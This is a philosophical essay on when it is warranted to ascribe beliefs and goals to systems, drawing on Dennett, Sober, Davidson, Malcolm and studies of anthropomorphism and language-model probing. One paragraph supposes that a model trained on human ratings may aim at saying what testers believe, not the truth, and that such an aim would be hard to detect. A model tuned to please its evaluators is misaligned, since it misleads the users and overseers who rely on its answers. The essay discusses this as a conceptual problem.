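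Chalmers reports that the altered model also advised people to fly to Rome if they wanted to see the tower. We could have predicted this by assuming that the model now believed the Eiffel Tower was in Rome. But when researchers gave it the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not answer "the Eiffel Tower". A person with that belief could normally give the travel advice and complete the sentence.

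McCarthy thinks that a good ascription of beliefs should include their obvious consequences. By that standard, it is at best partly correct to say that the model believes the tower is in Rome. Someone who relied on this description would predict the model's travel advice correctly but get its name for the tower wrong. This failure is less surprising given what the researchers changed. They had looked for the layer by disrupting the model's response to the words "The Eiffel Tower", not to "Rome".

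These methods also require a researcher to decide in advance which belief to look for, so they cannot reveal one that nobody has thought of. Feng and colleagues (2024) partly overcame this by training one probe for names, one for countries, and one to detect which name goes with which country. They could then work out that a model represented Greg as living in Italy without training a probe for that fact. Chalmers finds this promising but still far from a method that could list whatever a system believes, and none of these experiments tested for goals.

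### Predicting a language model by its goals

People who use a language model usually predict what it will do without looking inside it. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her train leaves at 4:10 and the station is twenty minutes away, and asks when she should leave. We can expect it to suggest a time no later than 3:50, because we assume it will use the information she has given it and try to help, but we cannot predict its exact words. Similarly, knowing that a strong chess program aims to win helps us predict the result of a game better than the individual moves.

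Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, asks whether these models have reasons for what they produce, as people do when they converse, or just emit text like a printer. He finds that treating them as having beliefs and desires gives us "considerable predictive power". But he thinks it implausible either that they have the desires behind human conversation or that they lack them. The prediction about the train works whether or not a chatbot is really conversing.

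*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein) considers both a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act. We need evidence of both, because a system could represent the world accurately without stable goals. The Othello network, for instance, seems to represent the board, but we can't tell from that alone whether it is trying to win or only to make legal moves.

We may also be able to predict a language model without attributing goals to it. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss the view that these models are like printing presses, which pass on what people have written. They defend this view against the objection that models produce new sentences, since the new sentences may get their meaning from the ones people wrote. They see a more serious difficulty in cases where a model seems to use a new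 name to refer to a new thing.

Someone who takes this view could also predict that the chatbot will say 3:50 or earlier. Written answers to such questions usually allow enough time to catch the train, and the model's answer will probably resemble them. But those answers allow enough time because the people who wrote them wanted to help, so this prediction also depends on goals.

A more general objection is that a description that fits a system's past behaviour may fail in new situations. Suppose a language model has answered ten thousand test questions correctly, and the testers believed all the correct answers. The results fit the aim of telling the truth and the aim of saying what the testers believe equally well. The two descriptions lead to different predictions only when the testers are wrong, so more questions to which the testers know the answers will not help us choose between them.

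This is similar to Kripke's problem about plus and quus, but the alternative is less far-fetched. Developers often train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to give high ratings to answers they agree with. Looking inside the model may not settle the question either. If we train a probe on the same ten thousand questions, it may find activity that matches the truth, but that activity will match what the testers believe just as well. We would need questions that the testers get wrong.

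Every prediction from past behaviour, including predictions about people, faces some version of this problem. The problem is worse for predictions from goals when we have no independent reason to expect good design. Dennett imagines visiting a planet of unfamiliar creatures. If they are the product of natural selection, he says, we can expect them to respond appropriately to at least some of the more common events in their environment. We could not infer from this how they would respond to something their ancestors had never met. Training gives us a similar reason to expect a language model to do well on questions like those it was trained on, but less reason when the questions are very different.

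### When unpredictable gadgets seem to have minds

Attributing goals to chess programs and language models is useful to the extent that it helps us predict them. But people also attribute minds to machines because they cannot predict them. *Making sense by making sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) reports a series of experiments on this tendency, and *Making Meaning by Seeing Human* (Waytz, 2013) summarises them.

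In one study, people who reported more computer malfunctions also attributed more of a mind to their computers. This does not show that the malfunctions were the cause, since people who already think of a computer as having a mind might be more likely to notice or remember its failures.

The researchers avoided this problem in their experiment with predictable and unpredictable gadgets, and in two similar studies that had the same result. Brain scans also showed more activity in regions associated with thinking about minds when people judged the unpredictable machines. This suggests that the participants were not just using a figure of speech, as when someone says that an old car has "a mind of its own". However, people can think about minds without believing that a machine has one.

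The researchers also tested whether wanting to predict a machine makes people more likely to see it as having a mind. Everyone watched videos of a robot, but only some were offered money for predicting what it would do. Those who were offered money described the robot in more human terms. The robot was equally predictable for both groups, which helps separate the effect of wanting to predict it from the effect of its predictability.

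Barrett and Johnson (2003) had people watch marbles moved by an electromagnet. People who controlled the magnet rarely described the marbles as having intentions, while people who didn't control it did so significantly more often. Eyssel and colleagues (2011) found that people who expected to interact with a robot saw it as more human if they expected it to be unpredictable rather than predictable.

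The later evidence is less clear. Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024) repeated a 2008 study that found lonely people were more likely to see gadgets as human. One such gadget, described in Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, is Clocky, an alarm clock on wheels that runs away so its owner has to get up to turn it off. According to Peer Community In, the new study did not reproduce the effect of loneliness. It did find that people anthropomorphised gadgets more when they thought them harder to control. This fits the results about unpredictability, but it is only a correlation, and a gadget can be hard to control but easy to predict.

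None of these experiments shows that attributing a mind to a machine helps people predict it. In another experiment, Waytz and his colleagues asked people to describe a puppy, a robot, some moving shapes and a mobile alarm clock, two of them in human terms and two objectively. Afterwards, people felt better able to understand and predict the things they had described in human terms. The researchers measured how confident people felt but did not test whether their predictions were accurate.

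Waytz asks whether someone is more likely to beat a chess computer if she anthropomorphises it. She probably is if this leads her to look for the computer's best move, as Dennett recommends. Merely thinking that the computer dislikes her won't help her predict its next move.

Attributing a goal to some machines would not help anyone predict what they do. Suppose an alarm clock like Clocky turned left or right at random, with an equal chance of each. One owner might think it was shy, and another that it was trying to annoy him, but each would predict its next turn correctly about half the time, no better than by tossing a coin.

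## Whether the need reflects only our own limits

The practical reason for attributing beliefs to a system depends on what the person attributing them can find out and calculate. An engineer who understands a thermostat completely does not need to say that it believes the room is cold, but someone who knows little about machines may find it helpful. The practical reason therefore seems to imply that whether the thermostat has a belief depends on who is looking at it, which would be odd.

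In *True Believers*, Dennett raises against his own view the objection that we need the intentional stance only because of our limits. He counts people as believers, but not his lectern, because the stance is often our only practical way to predict people and gives us no new predictions about the lectern. A physicist who could calculate the path of every particle would not need the stance for people either, so he could treat them as we treat the lectern. Dennett thinks it would be "intolerable" if something were a believer from one observer's point of view but not from a cleverer observer's.

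He answers that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that how well it would work is an objective fact. Similarly, someone who chooses to consult an astrologer can't choose whether the forecasts come true. But the clever physicist can accept this and still ask why he should think that people have beliefs when he can predict them so well without attributing any to them.

### The Martians and the stockbroker

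Dennett develops the objection with an example he credits to the philosopher Robert Nozick. Suppose some Martians are so intelligent that we are to them as thermostats are to engineers. They see Wall Street as a mass of moving particles. Without ever attributing a belief or a desire to anyone there, they can calculate days in advance what marks will appear on the paper tape that reports the closing Dow Jones average.

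Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing a real pattern. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate. He could have placed the same order with countless other movements, or somebody else could have placed it, with the same effect on the market. Dennett compares Martians who do not see this to someone who does not realise that various devices could serve as the spark plugs in an engine.

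The Martians can predict every event, but they lack a way of grouping events. They could calculate what would have happened if the broker had dialled with his other hand or sent a telegram, and each time they would find that the share price changed by the same amount. They could not say what these cases have in common, because a telephone call and a telegram are physically very different and are alike in being orders for 500 shares. Dennett needs to show that this grouping is more than a convenience for people who cannot follow the particles.

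### Real patterns

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) approaches this problem through pictures made of dots, each with ten rows of ninety. A program made each picture by alternating ten black dots with ten white dots in every row, which produces five black bars, and then changing some dots at random.

Describing a 900-dot picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Dennett calls this description the bit map. If the program changed only nine dots, we can instead give the rule and list the exceptions. Ten bits are enough to identify any one of the 900 dots, since 2^10 is 1,024. The list of nine exceptions therefore takes 90 bits. If the rule takes another 60, the whole description takes 150 bits instead of 900.

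When there are many exceptions, we need a more economical code than a plain list. The fewest bits that can generally identify which k of the 900 dots are exceptions is

log₂ (the number of ways to choose k dots from 900)

Dennett's pictures had between 1% and 50% of their dots changed. If we again allow 60 bits for the rule, and let these also cover the number of exceptions, the descriptions have roughly these lengths:

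| Dots changed | Bits for the exceptions | Total bits |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (1%) | 70 | 130 |
| 90 (10%) | 418 | 478 |
| 225 (25%) | 725 | 785 |
| 297 (33%) | 818 | 878 |
| 450 (50%) | 895 | 955 |

Using the rule makes the description shorter than the bit map for every picture except the one with half the dots changed. That picture is completely random, and including the rule makes its description longer than the bit map.

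Dennett counts a pattern as real if using it can make a description shorter than the bit map, even if nobody ever thinks of doing so. Naming the random picture "F" and sending only that letter would not count as a shorter description, because a general system of names would have to distinguish all 2^900 possible pictures. The names would need 900 bits as well.

This criterion does not mention the observer's abilities. A Martian who could memorise 900 dots at a glance would not need the rule, but a description using the rule would still be shorter.

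The criterion is harder to apply to beliefs. Dennett imagines a chess-playing computer, perhaps made of about ten trillion cells, in the Game of Life, the cellular automaton where McCarthy's robots live. We could predict the computer's next move by looking for a good one, which is vastly easier than updating trillions of cells hundreds of thousands of times. But the starting state and the rule for updating cells determine everything that will happen, so they are already a compact and exact description of the computer's whole history. Mentioning chess probably would not make that description any shorter. The intentional description saves calculation, which takes the Martians no effort, and it leaves out detail.

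Dennett accepts that we often want to leave out detail. For some purposes, it is enough to say that a picture shows five bars with a quarter of the dots changed, without saying which ones. "He ordered 500 shares" is far shorter than a list of the broker's particles, and it includes nearly everything about his telephone call that affects the market. Even the Martians would need a phrase like this to tell each other briefly what had happened.

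Our interests therefore help determine which details we leave out, but not whether we can still predict the market without those details. Nor did they determine which summaries worked for Israeli and Goldenfeld's cellular automata. This claim is more modest than saying the Martians have overlooked some part of Wall Street, but it is enough to show that the grouping is more than a convenience.

### The peg and the hole

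The Martians might accept that there is a pattern and still claim to have a better explanation of what the broker did. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that an explanation in terms of particles can be worse than a simpler one. His example is a rigid cubical peg, 15/16 of an inch on each side, and a board with two holes, a square one inch on each side and a circle one inch across. The peg goes through the square hole but not the round one.

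The explanation is simple geometry. A side of the peg is shorter than a side of the square hole, but the diagonal of its face is

(15/16) × √2 ≈ 1.33 inches

which is too long for the round hole. We could instead describe every particle in the peg and the board and calculate what happens. Putnam thinks that this would be a terrible explanation, if it were one at all, because it would bury the relevant facts under irrelevant ones. The geometrical explanation also covers any other rigid peg and board with the same measurements, whatever their particles are doing.

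Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, replies that telling people more than they want to know is different from failing to explain. Saying that the peg goes through the square hole because it is green would explain nothing, since the peg's colour has no effect on where it fits, whereas the peg's particles do.

Sober gives the example of smoking and cancer, where we plainly want the details. Suppose that every cigarette contains one of two harmful ingredients. The first gives a smoker a 20% chance of cancer and the second a 10% chance, and 70% of smokers inhale the first. The chance for smokers in general is then

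0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17

Someone who knows only that a woman smokes will put her risk at 17%, but could give a more accurate figure if they knew which ingredient she inhales. Sober concludes that broad and detailed explanations have different virtues, and that preferring one over the other is a matter of taste.

This seems right about explaining a single event, such as the broker's telephone call. But Sober distinguishes explaining an event from describing what several events have in common. "Each is either a pineapple or a prime number" is not a serious answer to the question of what pineapples and prime numbers have in common. A Martian could explain each order for 500 shares perfectly well, but he would be giving the same sort of answer if he described what the orders have in common by listing all the physical ways of placing one, with "or" between them.

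Sober also says what follows if the facts of physics at any moment settle all the other facts. In that case, adding beliefs to a complete physical description makes no difference to the probability of anything that happens later:

P(later events, given the physical facts and the beliefs) = P(later events, given the physical facts)

This confirms that the Martians could not improve their predictions by learning what the broker believes. But it does not show that he has no beliefs, because the same equation holds for the width of the peg. If the Martians know where all the peg's particles are, they learn nothing new when someone tells them that it is 15/16 of an inch wide, even though it does have that width.

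Sober suspects that many people go wrong here by misusing the sound rule that, when two hypotheses compete, it is reasonable to accept the one that better explains the evidence. But "the peg is too wide" does not compete with an account of the peg's particles, so someone who already has good evidence for both should not give up the first when she no longer needs it.

### Whether we can attribute beliefs to anything

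So the fact that a cleverer observer could manage without attributing beliefs is no argument against them. We still need a reason to accept them, and fitting what the system does is not enough, because the lectern's supposed belief fits too. Dennett's criterion for real patterns gives us a reason to reject the lectern's belief. "It stays where it is" already tells us everything about its movements, so adding that it believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world only makes the description longer, for a Martian as well as for us.

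McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, show that something like the lectern's belief can be attributed to every system in their mathematical model. They represent a system's outward behaviour as a transducer, which at each step has a certain probability of producing each possible output. The output it produces and the input it receives then determine its probabilities for the next step.

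To attribute beliefs and a goal to the system, we imagine an environment for it, which McGregor and colleagues call a teleo-environment. It responds to the system's outputs and supplies its inputs. At each step it also produces a signal for success or lack of success, which the system cannot observe. The attribution is permissible if no other behaviour would be more likely to succeed at least once in that environment. The imagined environment need not resemble the real one, since it represents the world as the system supposedly believes it to be.

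Suppose, for example, that a lamp is lit whenever its switch was up a moment ago. We imagine a world in which someone moves the switch at random. Each time the lamp responds correctly, a coin toss decides whether it succeeds, but one wrong response ends its chances for good. The actual lamp never responds wrongly, so it will succeed sooner or later with probability 1. A lamp that made its first mistake on the fourth response would get only three tosses, and its probability of success would be

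1 − (1/2)^3 = 7/8

The lamp therefore behaves exactly as it should if it believes it lives in this world and wants to succeed. McGregor and colleagues prove that every deterministic system is the unique best performer in some such environment. A system that behaves randomly cannot be the unique best, because its behaviour is a mixture of deterministic behaviours that would do equally well. But we can still imagine a world where it succeeds whatever it does, so no other system would do better.

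So we learn nothing about a system merely from being able to describe it as a rational believer. McGregor and colleagues doubt that it will often help to say that an agent believes it must do exactly what it does. They do not yet have a way to tell which permissible attributions are better than others. If we judge descriptions by their length, the lamp's supposed beliefs look worthless, because stating them means describing how the lamp behaves and then adding a story about coin tosses.

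According to McGregor and colleagues, if a system's behaviour is the best possible, we can always attribute to it beliefs that change according to Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. The only unusual requirement is that the system has to reason as if it has not succeeded yet, because otherwise nothing it does would matter.

This may not work for a system that is doing the best it can with a limited memory. Suppose a driver must take the second exit from a road but cannot remember whether he has passed the first. If he always turns off, he takes the first exit, and if he never does, he misses both. His best plan is to toss a coin at each exit, which gives him one chance in four of taking the second. McGregor and colleagues show that in a problem of this kind, we cannot attribute to the driver any beliefs that change as their rule requires. They suspect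 that such limits may help us tell better attributions from worse ones. If so, the limits that matter would be those of the system we are describing, and a Martian would have to take them into account too.

### Looking inside the system

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, propose a test that also uses the system's internal states. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a problem in which an agent cannot see the state of the world directly. The agent receives clues about that state and chooses actions that may change it, trying to get as much reward as possible over time.

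A machine passes the test if we can match its internal states to beliefs about the hidden state of the world in such a way that:

- whenever the machine receives an input, its new internal state matches the belief that Bayes' rule requires;
- its output is always the best action for an agent with that belief.

One of their examples is a machine whose internal state is a number between 0 and 1. We interpret this number as the machine's confidence that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. When the number is 0.5, the machine performs its second action, and if it receives input 1, its internal rule changes the number to 0.648.

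We can check this against the decision problem. Given the machine's confidence and the action it chose, the probability that the world is now in state 1 is 0.45. Input 1 has a probability of 0.9 in state 1 and 0.4 in state 2. Bayes' rule therefore gives

(0.45 × 0.9) ÷ (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.648

which is the number the machine reached. Biehl and Virgo's test requires this agreement for every internal state and every input that the problem allows.

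Dennett asks whether treating a system as a believer helps us predict it. Biehl and Virgo instead assume that we already know how the system works inside, so Martians could use their test. A machine can pass even if its beliefs are false, because the test requires only that they be consistent with one another and with what the machine does.

But a system can pass this test trivially too. For any deterministic machine of this kind, we can invent a world whose hidden state always copies the machine's internal state, and a reward for doing whatever the machine does in that state. The machine then "knows" the state of the world and always performs the best action. So looking inside a system does not by itself make attributing beliefs to it any less trivial.

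Millhouse (2021) suggests that a system is a good instance of a pattern if a short program can compute our interpretation of it. This criterion would exclude far-fetched interpretations that need a long list of special cases, such as reading a game of chess into the movements of air molecules. It might not exclude the lamp's supposed beliefs, though, since that interpretation is simple to compute.

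Jonathan Bennett's proposal in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* deals with the lamp better. He thinks we should attribute beliefs and desires only if they unify episodes that would otherwise have little in common. If a sea creature waves its tentacles whenever it detects a certain chemical, we can describe its behaviour completely in terms of one kind of stimulus and one kind of movement, so we have no reason to say that it wants food. Another animal may seek food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells. These episodes are united by the fact that each time the animal does something likely to get it food. The lamp and the thermostat are like the sea creature.

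Bennett's condition also helps with a real case in which the observers know the physics. *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (beim Graben, 2018) discusses tiny nickel spheres that float on water in an alternating magnetic field. The spheres form snakes that swim and pick up loose spheres, growing and speeding up as they go. Physicists can explain the snakes completely with known laws, but one of them joked that a snake has a bad temper, and a journalist wrote that it acts hungry. For beim Graben, this shows that a cleverer observer can still take the intentional stance. That is true, but the snakes swim erratically, and it seems enough to say that they pick up the spheres they meet. Bennett's condition gives us no reason to call them hungry unless they pursue spheres in different ways as their surroundings change.

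In *True Believers*, Dennett gives another reason why a thermostat's beliefs have so little content. If we connected the same device to a water tank, the state that was supposedly about temperature would be about the water level. As we gave the device eyes that could recognise shivering people, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy fuel, it would become harder to find anything it could do other than heat a room. So complexity matters partly because it leaves fewer plausible answers to what a belief is about, and this doesn't depend on how well we can calculate.

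### A machine that looks up its answers

Complicated behaviour may come from a very simple process. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined programmers writing down every sensible conversation that a person could have with a machine in an hour of typing. When the person types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. Its answers would be as sensible as the programmers could make them, and we could predict them fairly well by treating the machine as if it had beliefs. But Block thinks it would have no intelligence of its own, because it only looks things up.

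The table would have to be enormous. If the person could choose from only a thousand remarks at each turn, then after 27 turns there would be

1,000^27 = 10^81

possible sequences of remarks, which is more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe.

Dennett discusses this kind of explosion in *True Believers*, though he doesn't discuss Block's machine. He points out that a slight increase in what a system has to deal with can make its design many times more complicated. The brain is finite and compact, yet it can go on learning new words and behaviour almost without limit, so he infers that it must have some efficient way of generating responses. So although his test for belief is based only on behaviour, in practice a system would need a suitable internal organisation to pass it.

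This is a good reason not to worry about meeting Block's machine, but it leaves open whether the machine would have beliefs if it existed. Dennett says that being a believer consists entirely in being reliably predictable from the intentional stance, which seems to commit him to saying that the machine would have beliefs, at least for an hour. McGregor and colleagues' model represents only outward behaviour, so it cannot distinguish the machine from a person if both would give the same answers with the same probabilities.

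Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, discusses a similar case that Dennett mentions. Suppose some people turned out to be organic puppets that Martians controlled remotely. Dennett agrees that this would upset our assumptions about who has beliefs. Stich asks why it should, since the puppets would be just as predictable from the intentional stance as before.

Dennett could reply that the beliefs are better attributed to the Martians, because this also lets us predict what the puppets will do when the Martians change their plans or the signal fails. This reply less clearly works for Block's machine, since its programmers may be dead and no longer believe anything. Anyone who feels sure that the machine has no beliefs must therefore think that whether a system has beliefs depends on how it produces its behaviour, and not only on how well we can predict it.

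### Believers who make mistakes

Stich's main objection is that the intentional stance fits ordinary people badly, because it treats them as rational. He imagines a boy at a lemonade stand who gives him two cents too little in change. Most of us would assume that the boy is bad at sums. But an ideally rational believer would accept everything that follows from his beliefs, so he could not be bad at sums. On Dennett's early account, we should therefore first suspect that the boy has unusual information or goals. Perhaps he thinks that a quarter is worth 23 cents, or he wants to cheat.

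Dennett has replied in two ways. Sometimes he says that when people believe contradictory things, there is no coherent account of what they believe. He compares a theory of belief that permits some error to a rule of chess that permits some illegal moves. At other times he accepts that we learn from experience what mistakes people tend to make and correct our predictions accordingly, but he insists that these corrections presuppose a basic expectation of rationality.

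The second reply is more convincing, since there is nothing incoherent about a man who has miscalculated his bank balance. Stich also prefers it, but he thinks we compare other people with ourselves, not with an ideal. We easily understand mistakes we might make, such as an error in arithmetic. We find it much harder to understand a safety officer who knows that a red light means he must evacuate the building, sees the light, and says it never occurred to him to do so.

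If Stich is right, our attributions reflect limits of ours that have little to do with physics. If a creature reasoned very differently from us, we would find it hard to say what it believed, even if we could calculate its every movement. A Martian might find the creature easy to interpret, or might find us just as hard to interpret as we find the creature. Which beliefs an interpreter can put into words would then depend partly on the interpreter, but the boy would be bad at sums no matter who was watching him.

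### What a successful description shows

We have a practical need for an intentional description only if the description works and we have no usable alternative. The lack of an alternative reflects the limits of our instruments, our computers and the time we have. It is little evidence that the system has a mind, since we also lack a usable way to predict next month's weather, which has no mind. The description's success is better evidence, because it shows that the system's behaviour has a pattern that beliefs and desires capture, provided that we did not just choose them to fit what we had already seen.

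There may be more than one such pattern. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett imagines that Brown and Jones have different views of what a woman called Ella believes and wants. Both predict her behavior well in general, but they sometimes disagree, even about whether she will take her own life. Each is sometimes right when the other is wrong, and neither could improve by finding a pattern in their errors, because there is none. Dennett thinks there may then be no further fact about whose account gives her real beliefs. The philosopher Donald Davidson considered such rival accounts no more troubling than the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, but unlike Brown's and Jones's accounts, those scales do not lead to different predictions.

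Success also does not show that Ella's brain contains a separate state for each of her beliefs. Jerry Fodor thinks it must contain something like this if beliefs are real, while Dennett thinks the pattern in her behaviour could be the combined effect of many processes that do not resemble beliefs. The philosopher Paul Churchland agrees that we can predict people remarkably well by attributing beliefs to them, but expects neuroscientists to find a pattern so much better that we will stop doing so. Dennett replies that a more accurate description may be too cumbersome to be worth using.

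Churchland may turn out to be right, but the Martian example does not support his view. Even if we could predict from a man's cells, without mentioning his thirst, that he was about to pick up a glass of water, he might still be thirsty.

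## Why a partner in conversation must be credited with beliefs and intentions

The Martians who can calculate every movement on Wall Street have no practical need to attribute beliefs to a stockbroker. But suppose one of them telephones the broker and asks for the price of General Motors stock. The Martian could have calculated what sounds the broker would make. If he asks anyway and takes those sounds as an answer, it is hard to see how he can also hold that the broker knows nothing and means nothing.

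Philosophers have given at least three arguments that we must credit a partner in conversation with beliefs and intentions. One starts from what it is to assert something, another from what it takes to understand a speaker, and a third from the difference between reasoning with people and managing them.

### Asserting and intending

In *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, Malcolm (1968) imagines a future theory that explains and predicts every movement of the human body from the state of the nervous system, except movements caused by outside forces. He calls the view that such a theory is true "mechanism". The theory has no terms for desires or intentions. It could explain why a man's legs moved up a ladder, but the explanation would not include the fact that he was fetching his hat from the roof.

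Malcolm's argument goes roughly as follows:

1. If mechanism is true, the state of a person's nervous system is enough to produce every movement he makes, including those of his lips and tongue.
2. He would then have moved in the same way without any intention, so his intentions make no difference to what he does.
3. An intention that could never make a difference would not be an intention, so nobody has any.
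4. To assert something is to utter a sentence intentionally.
5. So if mechanism is true, nobody asserts anything, including that mechanism is true.

Malcolm argues that mechanism conflicts with the act of asserting it. He thinks the doctrine itself is consistent, and that the universe might have contained only organisms whose every movement a mechanistic theory could explain. But the claim "Mechanism is true and someone asserts that it is" is inconsistent.

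According to Malcolm, nobody can consistently assert that mechanism is true, or even that it may be true. A man who says "I am unconscious" has a similar problem, but other people can say it about him. Malcolm adds that anyone who says something for a reason says it intentionally. If mechanism were true, a person's claim that it was would have causes, but he could have no reasons of his own for making it.

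So far, the argument applies only to what speakers must think about themselves. Malcolm admits that someone could consistently say that mechanism is true of everyone else, though this would be a form of solipsism in which only the speaker has a mind. When a woman asks her friend the time, the argument implies that she has intentions, but not that he has any. To extend it to him, we must add that she takes "ten past four" as his answer. If an answer is an assertion, and asserting is intentional, she must take him to have said it intentionally.

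She could also learn the time without treating what she hears as an answer. If she rings the speaking clock and hears "ten past four", she need not suppose that the recording intends to tell her anything.

The philosopher Richard Swinburne (2011) argues that when scientists ask people when they formed an intention, for example to move a hand, the scientists are justified in believing the replies only if they think people give them because they intend to tell the truth. This is too strong as a general rule about words, since we can trust the speaking clock, which has no intentions, after comparing it with other clocks. But it is much harder to check independently when someone formed an intention, so the scientists have more need to rely on people's honesty.

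### Whether a physical explanation excludes an intention

Malcolm's critics mostly attacked his claim that a complete physical explanation leaves no role for intentions. The philosopher Alvin Goldman replied that a neural state may be sufficient for a movement even if the intention is also necessary. Suppose the man climbing to get his hat would have been in a different neural state if he had not wanted it. Then his actual neural state fully explains his climb, but he would not have climbed without wanting his hat.

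Similarly, the motion of the molecules in a pan of water can fully explain why a thermometer in the pan reads 90 degrees. This does not mean that the thermometer would have read 90 degrees if the water had been cold, because the molecules would then have moved differently.

Malcolm objected to the view that an intention is a neural state, on the grounds that it makes no sense to look for an intention's location in the brain. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Norman Malcolm (1911–1990)* notes, scientists often revise ordinary concepts as they learn more, and they might one day find good reason to give mental states a location. Another view is that a neural state causes both the intention and the movement, while the intention itself does nothing. Malcolm thought this absurd, because it would then be conceivable that everyone always did the opposite of what they intended.

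Douglas Long argues in *Agents, Mechanisms, and Other Minds* that Malcolm asks his opponents to show more than they need to. A man's wanting his hat may correspond to some complicated condition of his body on that occasion, even if no general rule matches such wants to one kind of neural state. Long also points out that a physical cause excludes only explanations that compete with it. If a man's right hand rises because of the nerves and muscles in his right arm, that rules out the explanation that he lifted it with his left hand, but not that he had a reason for lifting it.

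*Mechanism and Responsibility* (Dennett, 1973) explains why people might think that a partner in conversation need not be credited with beliefs and intentions. We usually look for physical explanations when something has gone wrong. Suppose a man cannot say the word "father". A psychoanalyst suspects unconscious hatred, and a neighbour suspects a bet. If a surgeon then finds a tiny lesion in the speech centre of the man's brain, we drop both explanations.

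Dennett thinks this example misleads us because the physical explanation is so simple. If a physiologist instead handed us "twenty volumes of fine print" on how a man's brain controls his behaviour, we could not conclude that the man never acts for reasons. A calculator's circuits may guarantee that it shows 108 for 18 × 6, but that does not cast doubt on the answer.

Dennett also holds that arguments can affect a causal chain. They set air in motion, which moves the listener's eardrums and then changes his brain. The important question is whether the words affect him as information. A man will flinch if someone creeps up behind him and yells "flinch, please!" in his ear, but not because he has understood the request and decided to grant it.

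Malcolm admits in a postscript that he has not really proved that complete physical and purposive explanations of the same movements are incompatible. He says that sounds tend to stop seeming like speech when he thinks of them as having neural causes, especially if he imagines a technician controlling them, and he wonders whether a misleading analogy is responsible. Dennett's distinction suggests that this may be so, because the technician bypasses the speaker's understanding of what is going on, while an ordinary neural cause may be part of that understanding.

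Without the claim that physics excludes intentions, Malcolm's argument is no longer an objection to a complete science of the brain. It still seems to show that nobody can consistently assert that there are no intentions. This bears on Paul Churchland's view that neuroscientists may discover that there are no beliefs or desires.

Churchland replied in 1981 that arguments of this kind assume what they have to prove. He imagined someone defending the old theory that living things contain a "vital spirit". The defender tells a sceptic that if there is no vital spirit, the sceptic must be dead and his words are meaningless noises. This is a bad argument because the sceptic denies that being alive requires a vital spirit. Churchland likewise denies that meaningful speech requires beliefs and intentions.

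Churchland's comparison with the sceptic about vital spirit is only partly fair, because that sceptic can say that by "being alive" he means breathing, eating and growing, whatever explains them. Churchland would need a similar way to identify assertions without mentioning what the speaker believes or intends. Lynne Rudder Baker has argued that eliminating beliefs would leave us unable to distinguish assertions from other noises. Churchland can answer that a future theory may provide the distinction. Malcolm's argument cannot rule this out, but anyone who now says he is asserting something is using a notion that, as far as we understand it, involves intention.

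### Understanding a stranger

Even if a hearer knows that someone is speaking intentionally, she may have no idea what he is saying. Donald Davidson argued in the 1970s that she can find out only by crediting him with many other beliefs.

Suppose a traveller shares a mountain hut with a stranger whose language she does not know. When it starts to rain, he looks out and says "teme". On the following days she looks out of the window, says "teme" and watches whether he nods. She assumes a nod means he agrees.

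| Day | Weather | Does he nod? |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Rain | Yes |
| Tuesday | Dry | No |
| Wednesday | Rain | Yes |
| Thursday | Snow, through a steamed-up window | Yes |

Whether he nods depends both on what "teme" means and on what he believes about the weather. If she knew what he believed, she could work out the meaning, and if she knew the meaning, she could work out what he believed. But she knows neither. At least two accounts fit the first three days:

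- "Teme" means that it is raining, and he is right about the weather every day.
- "Teme" means that it is dry, and he is wrong about the weather every day.

The nods alone do not rule out the second account. She rejects it because she assumes that he can see the weather about as well as she can. She is applying Davidson's principle of charity, the rule that to interpret a speaker we must assume that most of his beliefs are true and coherent by our own standards. Charity in this sense is a requirement of interpretation rather than a kindness to the speaker, because if the stranger could be wrong about anything at any time, "teme" could mean anything.

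Charity still allows her to discover his mistakes. On Thursday, she cannot tell whether "teme" covers snow as well as rain, or whether the stranger has mistaken snow for rain through the steamed-up window. So she wipes the window and says "teme" again. If he now shakes his head, he had probably mistaken the snow for rain, but if he nods, the word probably covers snow. In both cases, she assumes he is right about what he sees through the clean glass.

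The idea that he is always wrong becomes harder to maintain as she learns more. Suppose he puts on a waterproof coat whenever he nods at "teme" and goes out. She would have to say that he thinks it is dry and likes wearing waterproofs in dry weather, or that he is wrong about what the coat is for. If she keeps attributing errors like this to him, she will eventually have no reason to say that his beliefs are about coats or weather.

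An example from Dennett illustrates why beliefs come in large groups. Suppose a surgeon implants in Tom the belief that he has an older brother in Cleveland. When someone asks for the brother's name, Tom is baffled. If he is otherwise rational, he will remember that he was an only child and give up the belief. To make the belief last, the surgeon would have to add a name, childhood memories and much else. If Tom instead insists both that he is an only child and that he has an older brother, it is no longer clear what he believes.

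Davidson's argument can be put like this:

1. To take someone's sounds as saying something, a hearer must take them to mean one thing rather than another.
2. Her evidence is which sentences he accepts and when, and this depends on both what they mean and what he believes.
3. She can separate his meanings from his beliefs only by assuming that most of his beliefs are true and coherent by her lights.
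4. So if she takes him to be saying something, she must credit him with a large body of such beliefs.

Davidson's argument, unlike Malcolm's, applies directly to what a hearer must think about a speaker. The hearer can be an interrogator or an eavesdropper as well as a friend. Davidson thinks the argument also applies when both people speak the same language. In one of his examples, a companion with good eyesight sees a ketch and calls it a handsome yawl. Ketches and yawls are both two-masted sailing boats, but they differ in where the smaller mast stands. We would probably conclude that he uses "yawl" differently from us, not that he is wrong about where the mast is.

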